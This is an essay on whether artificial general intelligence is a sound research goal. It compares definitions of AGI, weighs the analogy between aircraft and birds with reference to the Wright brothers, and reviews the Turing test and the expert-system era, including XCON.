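# Is AGI a Useful Goal for AI Research, or Should the Field Aim at Narrower Capabilities?

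## AGI as a research goal and the case for narrower aims

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do, or learn to do, a very wide range of tasks at human level or above. OpenAI and Google DeepMind say they are trying to build it, and many researchers treat it as a north-star goal, the overarching aim that sets a field's priorities. Others want a different aim, some because they think AGI is not clearly enough defined, some because they think humans are the wrong model for machines, and some because they expect narrower systems to bring most of the practical benefit anyway.

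A narrow system does one job. Engineers build, train and test an email spam filter, for example, only to sort wanted mail from unwanted. A general-purpose model is a single trained model that people use for many jobs. The one behind ChatGPT can draft a letter to a landlord, translate a recipe and repair a spreadsheet formula. AGI has no undisputed example, but an imaginary one would be an office assistant that could do any desk job in the building or learn it about as fast as a good new colleague.

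How many kinds of task a system can do is separate from how well it does them. Musser points out in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (*Scientific American*, September 2026) that a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models (programs that learn to predict the next word of a text) were general but barely articulate.

### Where the label came from

*Position: Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) traces the ambition of building thinking machines to the 1956 Dartmouth conference, the start of modern AI research. By the 1990s the field was in one of its periodic slumps, or "AI winters", and anyone who talked about this ambition risked looking like a crank. The people who talked about it anyway came to call their goal AGI.

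Mark Gubrud used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 paper on military technology, for systems that rival or surpass the human brain. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, came up with it independently in 2001 for a book by Ben Goertzel (Burnell, Yamamori et al., *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, 2026). The word "general" distinguished AGI from narrow AI, the chess programs and other single-purpose systems that made up most of the field's output. Goertzel's book described AGI as systems with some self-understanding and self-control that can solve varied problems in varied settings and learn to solve new ones after their creation. That description doesn't compare AGI with people, and Goertzel still calls the human level "an arbitrary point". The criticism that AGI is inherently an attempt to copy humans therefore fits some later definitions better than the idea Goertzel's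 circle started from.

### Four definitions and what each counts as success

In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) wanted a measure that would apply equally to a person, a dog and a chatbot. Tests made for people were unsuitable because an IQ score only ranks someone against other people, and some of their tasks, such as arithmetic, are trivial for a machine. Legg and Hutter's informal definition is "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments."

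To make this exact they let an agent and an environment take turns. The agent sends an action, the environment returns an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, and the agent's goal is to collect as much reward as it can. One of their examples is a game with two coins, in which the player guesses how many heads will come up and wins a dollar for each correct guess. With fair coins the best policy is always to guess one, which is right half the time. With biased coins it may not be, and an intelligent player notices this after some rounds and changes its guess. Now write V(π, μ) for the total reward that agent π can expect in environment μ, a total that Legg and Hutter cap at 1. The agent's universal intelligence is

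Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over every environment that a computer could in principle simulate, and K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes μ. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so simple environments count most. There is no pass mark. Success is a higher number, and the top of the scale belongs to AIXI, a theoretical agent that nobody can actually build. The drawback, according to *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), is that nobody can apply the measure directly to a real system either.

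OpenAI's 2018 Charter defines AGI in economic terms, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Economists could look for evidence that a system meets this definition. Morris and colleagues like that it offers a way to measure progress and doesn't depend on how a machine does the work, but they object that some tasks associated with intelligence, such as artistic creativity, have no clear price. A system may also never be given a job it can do, for legal or social reasons. OpenAI also doesn't say whether "most" refers to kinds of job, hours worked or wages paid.

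Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind reviewed nine earlier definitions of AGI, then replaced the single threshold with a grid. It classifies systems by generality, either narrow or general, and by performance, measured against adults who have the relevant skill. "Emerging" means equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better, "Competent" at least the 50th percentile, "Expert" the 90th, "Exceptional" the 99th, and "Superhuman" better than everyone. A general system earns a level by reaching it on most cognitive tasks, including learning new skills, while physical tasks are optional. In September 2023 the group rated AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, as Superhuman Narrow AI, Siri as Competent Narrow AI, and ChatGPT as Emerging AGI. They thought Competent AGI, which no public system had reached, came closest to what most earlier writers had meant by AGI.

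They did not supply a test or say which tasks should count and what share of them a system must pass. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports a further criticism from Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, who argue that generality comes in degrees and should have its own five-level scale.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) proposes a scoring method. It defines an AGI as a system that equals or surpasses a well-educated adult in both the range of its mental abilities and its skill at each. The abilities come from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human cognition that psychologists distilled from a century of ability tests. Each of the ten broad abilities counts for 10% of the score and is divided into smaller parts with fixed weights. Mathematics, for example, consists of arithmetic, algebra, geometry, probability and calculus, worth 2% each. A system that scores 100% is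 an AGI. There is no official question set, and anyone can grade a system by hand with the best tests available at the time. The paper grades two of OpenAI's models.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
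| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

GPT-5 gets full marks in two abilities but zero for storing new memories. A grader might test that ability by asking for the ending of a draft novel the user shared the day before. Hendrycks and colleagues call such an uneven profile jagged. They add that developers hide the gaps by substituting a very long input text for memory and a search tool for reliable recall.

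The total scores deserve less trust than the individual rows because weighting the abilities equally is a choice. The authors concede that a system with 90% overall and no long-term memory would have a form of amnesia. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects that a system scoring 90% on speed gains nine points towards general intelligence even if it retains nothing from one session to the next. Burnell and colleagues, also at Google DeepMind, say that existing measures, including this one, cover too little of human cognition and lack solid comparisons with people. They propose giving AI systems and a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education the same tasks, then reporting where each system falls among the adults on each of ten faculties. So far they have illustrated the method only with hypothetical systems. The two scores from 2025 also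 predate every 2026 model.

*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) rejects all four definitions as inconsistent, unfeasible or unmeasurable, and maps how far apart they are on two axes. One axis runs from AI that can learn tasks to AI that can already do them. The other is scope, which narrows from any task at all, to any task humans can do, to the human tasks that matter. OpenAI's definition is at one corner of the map because it concerns AI that can already do paid work. The definition from Hendrycks and colleagues also mostly measures what AI can already do, but it covers human mental abilities whether or not anyone pays for them, and it measures learning chiefly through the memory score. The definition from Morris and colleagues is close by, though it makes learning new skills a condition of generality.

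Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence is the broadest in scope. Goldfeder and colleagues fault it for stressing ability over adaptability, which seems a little unfair. In discussing whether a young child is as intelligent as an adult, Legg and Hutter say that solving a hard problem at once shows experience, whereas intelligence lies in adapting as fast as the problem allows. Their agent also collects reward from its first move in an unfamiliar environment, so slow learning lowers its score. The distinction matters in practice because a model that finishes training with a good grasp of law, medicine and programming but cannot retain anything new would rate highly on ability and very poorly on adaptability.

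### What a goal does for a field

A shared aim attracts investment. Musser writes that the term AGI has steered trillions of dollars. In *Our principles*, OpenAI's chief executive, Altman (2026), ties the company's spending to a somewhat broader aim, explaining its purchases of "huge amounts of compute" by a belief in universal prosperity. He mentions AGI only twice and does not define it. Heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) remarked on this retreat from the Charter. A shared aim also attracts people. Goertzel recalls that he and his fellow dissenters thought the field needed to dream big again, and the man who coined the term AGI for Goertzel's book later helped found one of the largest laboratories.

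The aim also determines what researchers measure. Burnell and colleagues started from human cognition, found large gaps in the available tests of attention, learning, social cognition and metacognition (a system's knowledge of its own thinking), and began building tests to fill them. They would have built different tests if they had started from paid work. Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024), in *Unsocial Intelligence*, argue that such choices always involve a judgement about what is valuable. On their view, leaving physical tasks out of the definition ranks mental work above manual work and influences which machines people build.

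Some commitments depend on how AGI is defined. In its Charter, OpenAI commits to stop competing with, and start assisting, a safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does. The Charter gives a better-than-even chance of success within two years as a typical trigger. Rivals who define AGI differently could disagree about whether that condition has been met.

### Has AGI already arrived?

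*Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a February 2026 comment in *Nature*, argues that it does. Chen, Belkin and their two colleagues, who work in philosophy, computer science, linguistics and data science at the University of California San Diego, conclude that "by reasonable standards… we have artificial systems that are generally intelligent" (quoted in Daily Nous, *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*). They use a common informal definition of AGI, a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do, and assume that humans have general intelligence in varying degrees. They consider it dogmatic for sceptics to move the bar after every success.

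Some replies object to the reliance on behaviour. A commenter on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports (2026) argued that a large enough look-up table could in principle handle any task, so performance cannot define intelligence. *Statistical approximation is not general intelligence* (2026), a letter in *Nature*, similarly argues that behavioural tests may reward pattern matching. These objections are important for a theory of mind but less so for a research goal, because someone who wants a disease cured or a program written may not care whether the machine understands. Morris and colleagues define AGI by capabilities, not processes, for this reason.

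Other replies challenge the use of human-level intelligence as a yardstick. The philosophy blog post *Turing cycles* (2026) treats it as a set of related abilities, so a machine can have it in one sense and lack it in another. Rodriguez Louro and Rodger (2026), in *Why comparisons between AI and human intelligence miss the point*, hold that human intelligence is social, embodied and collective, and that comparing a machine with one person leaves out most of it. A 2026 article in *Science* proposes judging whether a system's strengths and weaknesses suit a particular role, instead of placing systems on a single scale that runs up to and beyond human level. This account of the article comes from *Beyond the Turing Test*, a summary by CHIA, the Cambridge centre where one of the article's authors works.

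The argument flared up again when OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and suggested that AGI might have arrived or be imminent. Musser collected the reactions. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google dates AGI to the first language models, because people could ask them to do an open-ended range of things. Joscha Bach, an early AGI researcher, denies that AGI has arrived, because a truly intelligent system would not need to read the entire internet. Goertzel finds that Astra only does faster what he could do himself, and that it lacks a creative spark. The three may well agree about what the models can do. Their verdicts depend on the quality each values most, which is breadth for Agüera y Arcas, efficient learning for Bach and originality for Goertzel.

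If serious researchers can declare AGI achieved by picking one reasonable definition over another, its supporters have a problem, because a laboratory cannot use such a goal to decide what to work on next. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* reports that Altman said in 2024 that he no longer thought of AGI as "a moment in time". Critics also need a definition. If the word has no meaning, they cannot also say that AGI is far off, or that narrow systems will match its benefits. And if today's general-purpose models do qualify, the advice not to pursue AGI comes after it has been built, and whatever those models are good for counts in favour of the goal.

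### Three claims that people run together

Much of the confusion in this debate comes from conflating three claims: that AGI is a bad concept, that it is a bad goal, and that narrow systems can deliver the benefits expected from general ones.

The complaint against AGI as a concept is about what it means and how to measure it. It would gain support if competent graders reached different verdicts when applying the same definition to the same system, or if a high score did not help predict how a system handles unfamiliar tasks. Vagueness alone is not enough to support it, because medicine works with a contested idea of health. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues class both health and intelligence as "thick" concepts, which mix description with a judgement about what is good.

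Whether AGI is a bad goal depends on the consequences of pursuing it. The clarity of the concept doesn't settle the question, because a muddled concept may still inspire good work, as Goertzel's circle hoped, and a clear one may lead to wasteful or dangerous work. The evidence is mostly historical and concerns what researchers with a grand aim discovered and neglected, and how they fared after trading it for a smaller one.

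The case for narrow systems is a claim about performance and cost, and a person can accept much of it while rejecting the other two arguments. Hendrycks and colleagues defend a definition of AGI, but they cite the iPhone as a narrow technology worth billions. For that reason, they reject a profit-based definition like the one OpenAI and Microsoft have reportedly used. Testing the claim requires comparing specialised and general systems on the same tasks. A fair test would include the cost of building and maintaining a separate system for every task. It would also record whether the specialised system was built from a general-purpose model, since its results would then be partly due to that model.

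## Aircraft and birds: the analogy with artificial flight

Critics who think AI should not be modeled on human beings often cite the history of flight. They say inventors spent centuries trying to build artificial birds and succeeded only when they gave up imitation and studied lift, power and control. They conclude that AI researchers should likewise stop trying to build artificial people. This is mainly an argument about goals. Some people also use it to support narrow systems, but that conclusion needs its own evidence.

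Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig joke in their widely used AI textbook that no aeronautical engineering textbook tells its readers to build a machine that could pass for a pigeon among pigeons. Yazdani and Whitby (1987), in *Artificial Intelligence*, had earlier compared intelligent objects with flying ones to answer the philosopher John Searle, a well-known opponent of the idea that computers can think. They wanted a science of intelligence whose laws would hold for people and machines alike, just as the laws of aerodynamics hold for gulls and jumbo jets without making either the standard for the other.

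### The Turing test as a research goal

In the 1990s the flight argument was directed at the Turing test, since hardly anyone yet used the term AGI. Alan Turing's 1950 paper describes a game in which a judge exchanges typed messages with an unseen man and woman and has to work out which is the woman, while the man tries to mislead him. Turing then asked what would happen if a machine took the man's place. In most later writers' versions, the judge has to tell a machine from a human being. Turing expected that in about fifty years an average judge would have at most a 70% chance of getting it right after five minutes of questions.

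In *Turing Test Considered Harmful* (1995), Hayes and Ford treated the Turing test as a serious research goal and concluded that AI should drop it. Several of their objections would apply to any goal that measures success by likeness to a natural model.

One objection to imitation as a test is that it doesn't measure partial progress. A machine passes when the judge fails to find a difference, but the judge may not have looked hard enough. Psychology students learn early on not to design experiments that succeed by detecting nothing. Hayes and Ford imagine a man who is pretending to be a woman and sounds unfeminine in only a tenth of what he says. He will lose almost every time, so his results will look much like those of a man who makes no effort. Whitby (1997), in *Why The Turing Test is AI's Biggest Blind Alley*, calls such an all-or-nothing standard "worse than useless" for guiding research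 at an early stage.

The outcome also depends on what the judge knows. Hayes and Ford mention studies by the linguist Robin Lakoff, who found that American women used a wider range of colour words than men and would distinguish crimson from scarlet where a man would say red. A judge who has read Lakoff is harder to fool, and the next discovery about how women talk will make the game harder again. The judges' knowledge also mattered at the Loebner competition, which put the test into practice. Judges recognised many programs at once because the programs resembled Eliza, a 1960s chatbot that had struck some of its first users as quite human. Some judges also took a woman for a machine because she wrote long, well-constructed paragraphs.

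A machine in an imitation game has to hide whatever it does better than the humans it imitates. The winning program at the Loebner competition sometimes mistyped a word on purpose, then corrected it at human typing speed. Hayes and Ford conclude that the Turing test calls for "an artificial con artist". French (2012), in *Moving Beyond the Turing Test*, adds that a judge can always ask about having a body. For example, the judge could ask what happens when someone puts their palms together with the two middle fingers folded down and tries to part each of the other pairs of fingers. The ring fingers won't separate. A machine without hands can know this only if somebody has written it down, so the judge would learn nothing about its intelligence if it didn't know.

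Whitby calls the products of such research "intellectual statues" and thinks people need intellectual tools instead. He argues that the world has no shortage of human intelligence and that buyers adopt a new technology quickly only where existing ones are clearly deficient. He imagines something like a workbench that lets its operator do far more than before, or a system that runs unnoticed in the background. Hayes and Ford make the same comparison with hydraulic power, which adds to the strength of human muscles without looking or working like an arm.

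These objections apply unevenly to the definitions of AGI. The scores proposed by Hendrycks and colleagues and the levels proposed by Morris and colleagues both allow for partial progress. They still depend partly on a judge, because somebody has to choose the tests. No definition of AGI requires a system to hide its strengths, but the Hendrycks score gives no credit for them above a certain point. GPT-5 already has the full 10% for mathematics, so a laboratory guided by the score alone would have no reason to improve the model's mathematics further, however useful that might be.

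Whitby's objections have held up better than his forecasts. He expected work on direct imitation to produce curiosities like Eliza and few useful products. Large language models first learn to predict text that people wrote, which is fairly literal imitation, and companies have built a huge industry on them. Imitating people turned out to be a very effective training method, even if it is a poor test of a machine. Whitby could fairly reply that most customers pay for working code and quick answers, not for the experience of being fooled.

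### What the pioneers took from birds

Hayes and Ford say that flight advanced rapidly once engineers had "clearly-defined functional goals, separated from any notion of imitating biology". They place the man-carrying gliders of the German engineer Otto Lilienthal "as late as 1880", but according to the Otto Lilienthal Museum's *The aeroplane models of Lilienthal*, his first successful manned glider flew in 1891 and covered up to about 80 feet. By 1893 he was gliding 800 feet from a hill 200 feet high. He had made more than 2,000 flights when he died in a crash in 1896.

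Hayes and Ford write that nobody discovered the airfoil (the curved wing section that produces lift) in nature, because a real bird's wing is too complex and flexible to suggest the idea. But the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission reports that Otto Lilienthal tabulated the air resistance of birds' wings with different amounts of camber, or curvature, and concluded that flight needed the curve because a flat surface offered less resistance. The title of his 1889 book translates as *Birdflight as the Basis of Aviation*. The Otto Lilienthal Museum credits his research on birds and airfoils with founding the science of wing aerodynamics. A museum named after him may be generous about his influence, but the measurements are real.

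Lilienthal also tried to copy birds' flapping, but failed. From 1893 he worked on a glider with wings meant to flap, driven first by muscle and then by a small engine that ran on carbon dioxide. The tests went badly, but in 1896 he built a larger flapping machine, which he probably never tried out. He gained a great deal from copying the shape of birds' wings but very little from copying their motion.

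Orville and Wilbur Wright inherited his figures. Engineers of the time predicted the lift L of a wing from the formula

L = k × S × V² × C

where S is the area of the wing, V is its speed through the air, and C is a number that depends on the wing's shape and its angle to the wind, which the Wrights looked up in Lilienthal's table. The remaining factor, k, was Smeaton's coefficient, a value of 0.005 that an English engineer had worked out in the eighteenth century for the design of windmills. According to NASA, the brothers' 1901 glider produced only a third of the lift they had predicted.

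The Wright brothers suspected that Lilienthal's table of lift figures was wrong. To check it, they laid a bicycle wheel on its side, fixed a flat plate and a small curved wing to it, mounted it on the front of a bicycle and pedalled around Dayton as fast as they could. If the table was right, the forces on the plate and the wing would balance and the wheel would stay still. The wheel turned, but the device was too crude to show why, so they built a wind tunnel, a wooden box with a fan at one end and a balance inside to measure the forces on model wings. They tried up to 200 shapes, then tested a few dozen carefully, changing one feature at a time.

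The wind tunnel results surprised the Wrights. The U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission's *Further Gliding and Wind Tunnel Experiments* recounts that Lilienthal's table was largely correct and Smeaton's coefficient was wrong. The table came from work on birds' wings, and the coefficient came from work on windmills. The Wrights had also applied the table to wings with different proportions from Lilienthal's, and found his wing curve inefficient. They moved its highest point from the middle of the wing to about a quarter of the way back from the front edge. Their 1902 glider flew much better and led directly to the powered aircraft of 1903.

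The brothers' best-known invention was wing warping, a way to balance and turn by twisting the two ends of the wings in opposite directions so that one side lifts more than the other. How much it owed to birds is harder to settle. In 1900 Wilbur wrote to Octave Chanute, an older glider enthusiast, that buzzards right themselves after a gust by twisting their wing tips, and that a buzzard doing this "becomes an animated windmill and instantly begins to turn". Flying magazine, also following Wilbur's account, says the brothers noticed the movement in a flock of pigeons. Smithsonian Magazine (2020) says they watched vultures to confirm an idea they already had. Orville later said he could think of nothing original that they had learned from birds. He compared learning from birds to learning magic from a magician, where you notice the important movements only after you know the trick.

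By then the question had become a legal one. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Critical Twist* (1989) reports that the Wrights sued a rival aircraft builder, Glenn Curtiss, in 1909, and that he replied that others had discovered the principle before them. His reply had some basis. Wilbur had read a book by Étienne-Jules Marey on the action of birds' wings before he started, and a French inventor, Louis-Pierre Mouillard, had a patent from 1897 on a related device. Wilbur's letter is better evidence than Orville's recollection because he wrote it nine years before the lawsuit. But it doesn't show that the brothers watched birds before they had the idea, since they had already tried it on a kite in the summer of 1899.

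Wilbur Wright got the idea for the mechanism from a cardboard box rather than a bird. Smithsonian Education's *Wing Warping* describes how, while talking to a customer in the brothers' bicycle shop, he picked up an empty inner-tube box and pressed on its opposite corners. The ends twisted in opposite directions while the box kept its shape, and he saw that wires could do the same to a pair of wings. The brothers braced the wings using the methods of American bridge builders. Their experience with bicycles also helped, since a bicycle is unstable too and stays upright only because its rider keeps correcting it. A few years later, the French experimenter Robert Esnault-Pelterie decided that twisting would weaken a wing and used separate movable surfaces instead. These became ailerons, the hinged flaps that aircraft still use to bank. Ailerons create unequal lift, as the buzzard does, but without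 twisting the wing.

Whitby's account holds up better under this check than Hayes and Ford's. He grants that many serious pioneers studied birds closely, Lilienthal above all, but holds that working aircraft came from a better understanding of aerodynamics. He adds that biologists then learned about birds from aviation. When a pilot first soared in a rising column of warm air in 1928, many biologists still believed that birds soared this way because the sun heated the air inside their hollow bones.

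### Mechanism, standard and range

People who say that AI should not copy humans may be objecting to any of three kinds of copying. One is copying the mechanism, by building a machine with flapping wings or imitation brain cells. Another is making resemblance the standard of success, so that the machine counts as finished when it can pass for the animal or, as in the Turing test, for a human. The third is copying the range of abilities, by trying to build a machine that can do everything the animal or human can do, by whatever means.

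The pioneers' experience supports copying some natural mechanisms and leaving others, but it gives no rule for choosing them in advance. Lilienthal could not have known that the wing's curve would matter and the flapping wouldn't until he had tested both. Hayes and Ford themselves say that copying as much as possible made good sense when people knew almost nothing about how flight works.

Their case against the standard is much stronger. No aircraft could pass for a bird, and no passenger has ever complained about it.

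Most definitions of AGI require a machine to match the range of human abilities. Morris and colleagues deliberately leave open how a system does its work, and Hendrycks and colleagues take their list of abilities from human psychology but don't require a machine to exercise them as humans do. An objection to copying mechanisms or standards therefore applies to neither definition. To count against AGI, the flight analogy has to show that engineers were right to give up on matching the bird's range of abilities.

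Aircraft lack many of the abilities of birds. Hayes and Ford doubted in 1995 that an aeroplane would ever land on a branch or scoop a swimming fish out of the sea. Birds also regrow damaged feathers, find their own fuel, reproduce, use much less energy and take off from rough ground without a runway. In return, aircraft can fly at three times the speed of sound, far above the clouds, and carry hundreds of people across an ocean. This was a good trade because people wanted to cross oceans and had little interest in landing on branches. Whitby points out that engineers also use the science of flight to steer spacecraft back into the atmosphere, which birds have no need to do.

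### In defence of the bird

The roboticist Rodney Brooks says that people bring up flight with him almost every week. In *Steps Toward Super Intelligence II, Beyond the Turing Test*, he accepts that a machine may reach human-level intelligence without working much like a human, but he resists the conclusion that researchers can ignore humans. He notes that engineers still study birds and insects, which is why jet aircraft now have winglets, the upturned tips on their wings. He adds that nobody can yet fly up from the garden and sit in a tall tree, and that taking off without a runway requires a large and very noisy machine, so making aircraft a little more like birds could help.

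Brooks also has a practical reason. Suppose a robot looks after an old man at home. It has to work out what he means by "the red thing over there", hold an object where he can see it, and notice whether he has understood. Brooks thinks that people will not accept machines they cannot understand, and that a machine would be easier to understand if it had a lot in common with us. He is partly right, and this limits Whitby's contrast between statues and tools, since a tool that works with people has to suit them. But the robot mostly needs knowledge of people, which it can have without being much like them, just as a vet can understand horses.

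Other defenders of learning from nature divide flying machines into two families. Airships flew about fifty years before the first aeroplane and took nothing from birds, but they were slow and hard to steer. Aeroplanes took the wing from birds. On this view, AI programs with hand-written rules are the airships, and neural networks, whose inventors started from a rough model of brain cells, are the aeroplanes. For decades the hand-written programs looked far more impressive. They beat chess grandmasters while networks managed little more than reading handwritten postcodes. Networks have since overtaken them in most areas. Networks differ from brains in many ways, and brains probably don't learn by the method engineers use to train networks. But both have a web of connections that grow stronger or weaker with experience, much as a metal wing and a gull's wing share the airfoil shape.

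This analogy is a fair answer to anyone who says we can learn nothing from nature, but it is less useful for deciding what to borrow next. Aerodynamics explains why the airfoil matters and feathers don't. Nobody has an equally good theory of intelligence, so the claim that connections matter to the mind as the airfoil matters to flight rests on the success of neural networks so far.

### If planes are simpler than birds

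*Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* (Kokotajlo, 2021) uses the same history to argue that AGI may be easier to build than the brain's complexity suggests. It responds to the claim that human-level AI must be far off because the brain is so complex, mysterious and efficient. Kokotajlo replies that evolution produces complex, efficient designs even where a simple, wasteful one would work. A brain ten times the size would use ten times the energy and would not fit through the birth canal, so selection favored designs that saved energy and space. An engineer with a power station has much less need for such savings. The brain would therefore look just as intricate even if a crude network ten times as big could match it.

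On this view, someone who points to a feature that brains have and machines lack must also show that AI needs the feature and that engineers won't find a way to supply it fairly soon. Kokotajlo's example is that people learn from far less data than machines do. This difference proves little by itself, because aeroplanes work fine even though a bird that burned energy as wastefully would soon die. A better version of the argument would add that jobs such as running a company offer too few examples for a system that needs so much data, and that larger networks won't solve this problem. He thinks this is a good argument but isn't convinced, because he suspects someone in 1895 could have argued just as plausibly that flying machines would need a bird's efficiency or its skill at steering.

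Kokotajlo and an assistant collected figures on the power-to-weight ratios of engines and found that powered flight arrived at about the time engines matched bird muscles on this measure. He infers that engines determined the decade in which people first achieved powered flight, while insight and experiment determined only who did it. In AI, the size of a network and the length of its training might play the role of the engine, and the comparable milestone would be a network as large as a human brain that trains for as long as a human lifetime. Kokotajlo calls this weak evidence, and it is, because the figure for birds comes from a single species, many of the figures for steam engines include the weight of the whole locomotive, and flight is only one invention.

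Brooks, by contrast, argues that the machines that failed in the 1890s had seemed to have enough power and lift, but their designers lacked a means of control. Wilbur Wright made a similar point in his letter to Chanute, reproduced by Smithsonian Education, when he wrote that people could fly without motors "but not without knowledge and skill". Lilienthal had already shown this in his gliders. Kokotajlo would reply that an engine a hundred times stronger for its weight would have lifted even a clumsy design with a rotor at each end. He may be right, but nobody had such an engine in 1903. Good engines and good controls arrived within a few years of each other, so this case alone cannot show whether a lack of power or a lack of control had been holding flight back.

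Their forecasts for AI differ just as widely. Brooks thinks that AI lacks at least a hundred things as important as control was to flight, though he doesn't explain how he counted them. The record of large language models supports Kokotajlo on one point, since they do a great deal of useful work without some abilities that every human has, such as long-term memory, which GPT-5 lacks.

### Does the analogy tell against generality?

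The history of flight makes a good case against human likeness as a goal, but it is a much worse guide to how general AI should be, because flying was already a single ability that people had picked out from everything a bird can do. The dispute is over whether AI research should pick out abilities in this way or pursue all of them at once. A supporter of narrow systems can accurately say that engineers copied the one ability of birds worth having. A supporter of AGI can say, just as accurately, that an airliner will carry almost anything to any city with a runway, and that nobody builds a new type of aircraft for each route.

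The critics who made the analogy popular do not consistently favour narrow AI either. Hayes and Ford are happy with machines that do one thing well, and look forward to owning several for jobs such as mowing the lawn and preparing their taxes. But they also want a general science of cognition that covers dogs and computers as well as people. Whitby asks for an account of intelligence that mentions neither humans nor machines. Ten years later Legg and Hutter supplied one, and it is broader than any human-centred definition of AGI. Taken to its conclusion, Whitby's version of the argument abandons the human model in favour of greater generality.

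Engineers could leave out a bird's other abilities because an aircraft doesn't need them to cross the Atlantic. It cruises just as well without being able to perch. AI research could save effort in the same way only if mental abilities were as easy to separate, and the evidence so far is mixed. GPT-5's missing memory shows that some can be separated, but Brooks gives a reason to doubt that this goes very far. In place of the Turing test, he proposes two jobs, the care robot and a planner that could design a hospital's dialysis ward as if nobody had ever built one. He chose them for their usefulness, and neither involves passing for a person. Yet the planner would still need a broad understanding of people's lives. It has to consider corridor widths, fire regulations, insurers' questions, patients stuck in traffic, and how to keep relatives from getting bored in the waiting room, mostly without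 being told to.

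## Expert systems: an earlier turn to narrow AI

In the 1970s and 1980s, much of the AI field turned from general problem-solving to expert systems, programs that do one specialist task using rules collected from human experts. The term "AGI" didn't exist yet, but these researchers made much the same choice that AGI's critics now recommend.

### Why funders turned to applications

Early hopes for general AI were high. In 1960 Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, predicted that in much less than 25 years machines would be technically able to replace people in every function of an organisation. The methods he relied on could not achieve this. Most early programs searched through possible sequences of actions, and the number of sequences grows exponentially with their length. With ten choices at each step, there are a million possible six-step plans.

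Britain's Science Research Council asked James Lighthill, an eminent applied mathematician, to review the field. His 1973 report backed practical work on industrial automation and the use of computers to study the brain, but opposed funding the ambitious attempt to unite the two in a science of machine intelligence. According to *There Was No 'First AI Winter'* in Communications of the ACM, the council commissioned the review specifically to justify withdrawing money from Donald Michie's laboratory in Edinburgh, the country's most important AI centre.

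The United States had its own reasons for the change. ARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, had reportedly spent more on AI than the rest of the world combined and asked for little in return. In 1973 Congress, worried about military influence over universities during the Vietnam era, barred the agency from funding research without a direct military use. The agency added "Defense" to its name, becoming DARPA, and attached more conditions to its grants.

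Senator (2026), in *Implications for AI Research*, calls the years that followed "the first AI winter", as the usual account does. But membership of the main AI group in the ACM, an American computing society, rose from 1,241 in 1973 to about 3,500 by mid-1978. Membership measures interest rather than funding, and the few elite laboratories that had depended on ARPA grants may well have suffered. Still, funders seem to have redirected the field more than they shrank it.

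Researchers also had a scientific reason to narrow their aims. They had found that a program needs a great deal of background knowledge even to follow a simple conversation. They thought they could write down what a specialist knows about one subject, but not everything people know. Edward Feigenbaum's group at Stanford built Dendral, which worked out the structure of chemical compounds from laboratory measurements, and then Mycin, which diagnosed blood infections.

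### How a rule-based expert system works

Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), in *Expert Systems*, define these programs as systems that reach expert-level performance by using explicit representations of knowledge. In most of them the knowledge takes the form of if-then rules. Imagine a program with only two, for checking computer orders:

- Rule 1: if the order contains a disk drive but no controller to run it, add a controller.
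- Rule 2: if the order contains a disk drive and a controller but no cable to connect them, add a cable.

A customer orders a processor and a disk drive. Rule 1 applies, so the program adds a controller. The order now meets the condition of rule 2, so the program adds a cable. No other rule applies, so the program stops. Neither rule refers to the other, and it doesn't matter which was written first. Engineers call this process forward chaining. Other systems chain backward, starting from a possible conclusion, such as a particular infection, and looking for facts that would support it.

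The inference engine, the part of the program that matches rules to facts, is separate from the rules. Feigenbaum's group could therefore remove Mycin's medical rules and offer the rest as Emycin, a "shell" to which other people could add their own rules. Knowledge engineers interviewed experts, wrote candidate rules, ran them on test cases and traced each mistake to the rule that caused it. Feigenbaum claimed that a few hundred well-chosen rules were enough to match a skilled professional.

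But if the manufacturer releases a disk drive with a built-in controller, Rule 1 will still add a separate one, and the program won't flag the mistake. Somebody has to notice it, find the rule and rewrite it.

### XCON at Digital Equipment Corporation

The most famous expert system, R1, did this kind of work on a large scale. Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) let customers choose from many components for its VAX computers, and some orders combined incompatible parts or lacked essential ones. Technical editors checked every order by hand, which delayed production, and many attempts to automate the job had failed. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University and his colleagues then built R1, which DEC renamed XCON. It corrected each order and worked out where every component should go in the cabinets.

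The rules were much more detailed than the two above. The University of Auckland's *Configuring the Computer System* reprints one in plain English. It has 14 conditions and five actions just to put one type of disk drive in the top space of a cabinet and connect it. The conditions cover details such as the model of computer, which other drives still need a place, and whether another type of cabinet has any room left.

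XCON needed more than Feigenbaum's few hundred rules. Polit writes in *R1 And Beyond*, an insider's account of AI at DEC, that the system had about 750 rules when the company received it in 1980. It had about 1,000 a year or so later and 2,500 by the middle of the decade. Soloway, Bachant and Jensen (1987) counted 6,200 in *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME*, and by September 1988 there were 10,129.

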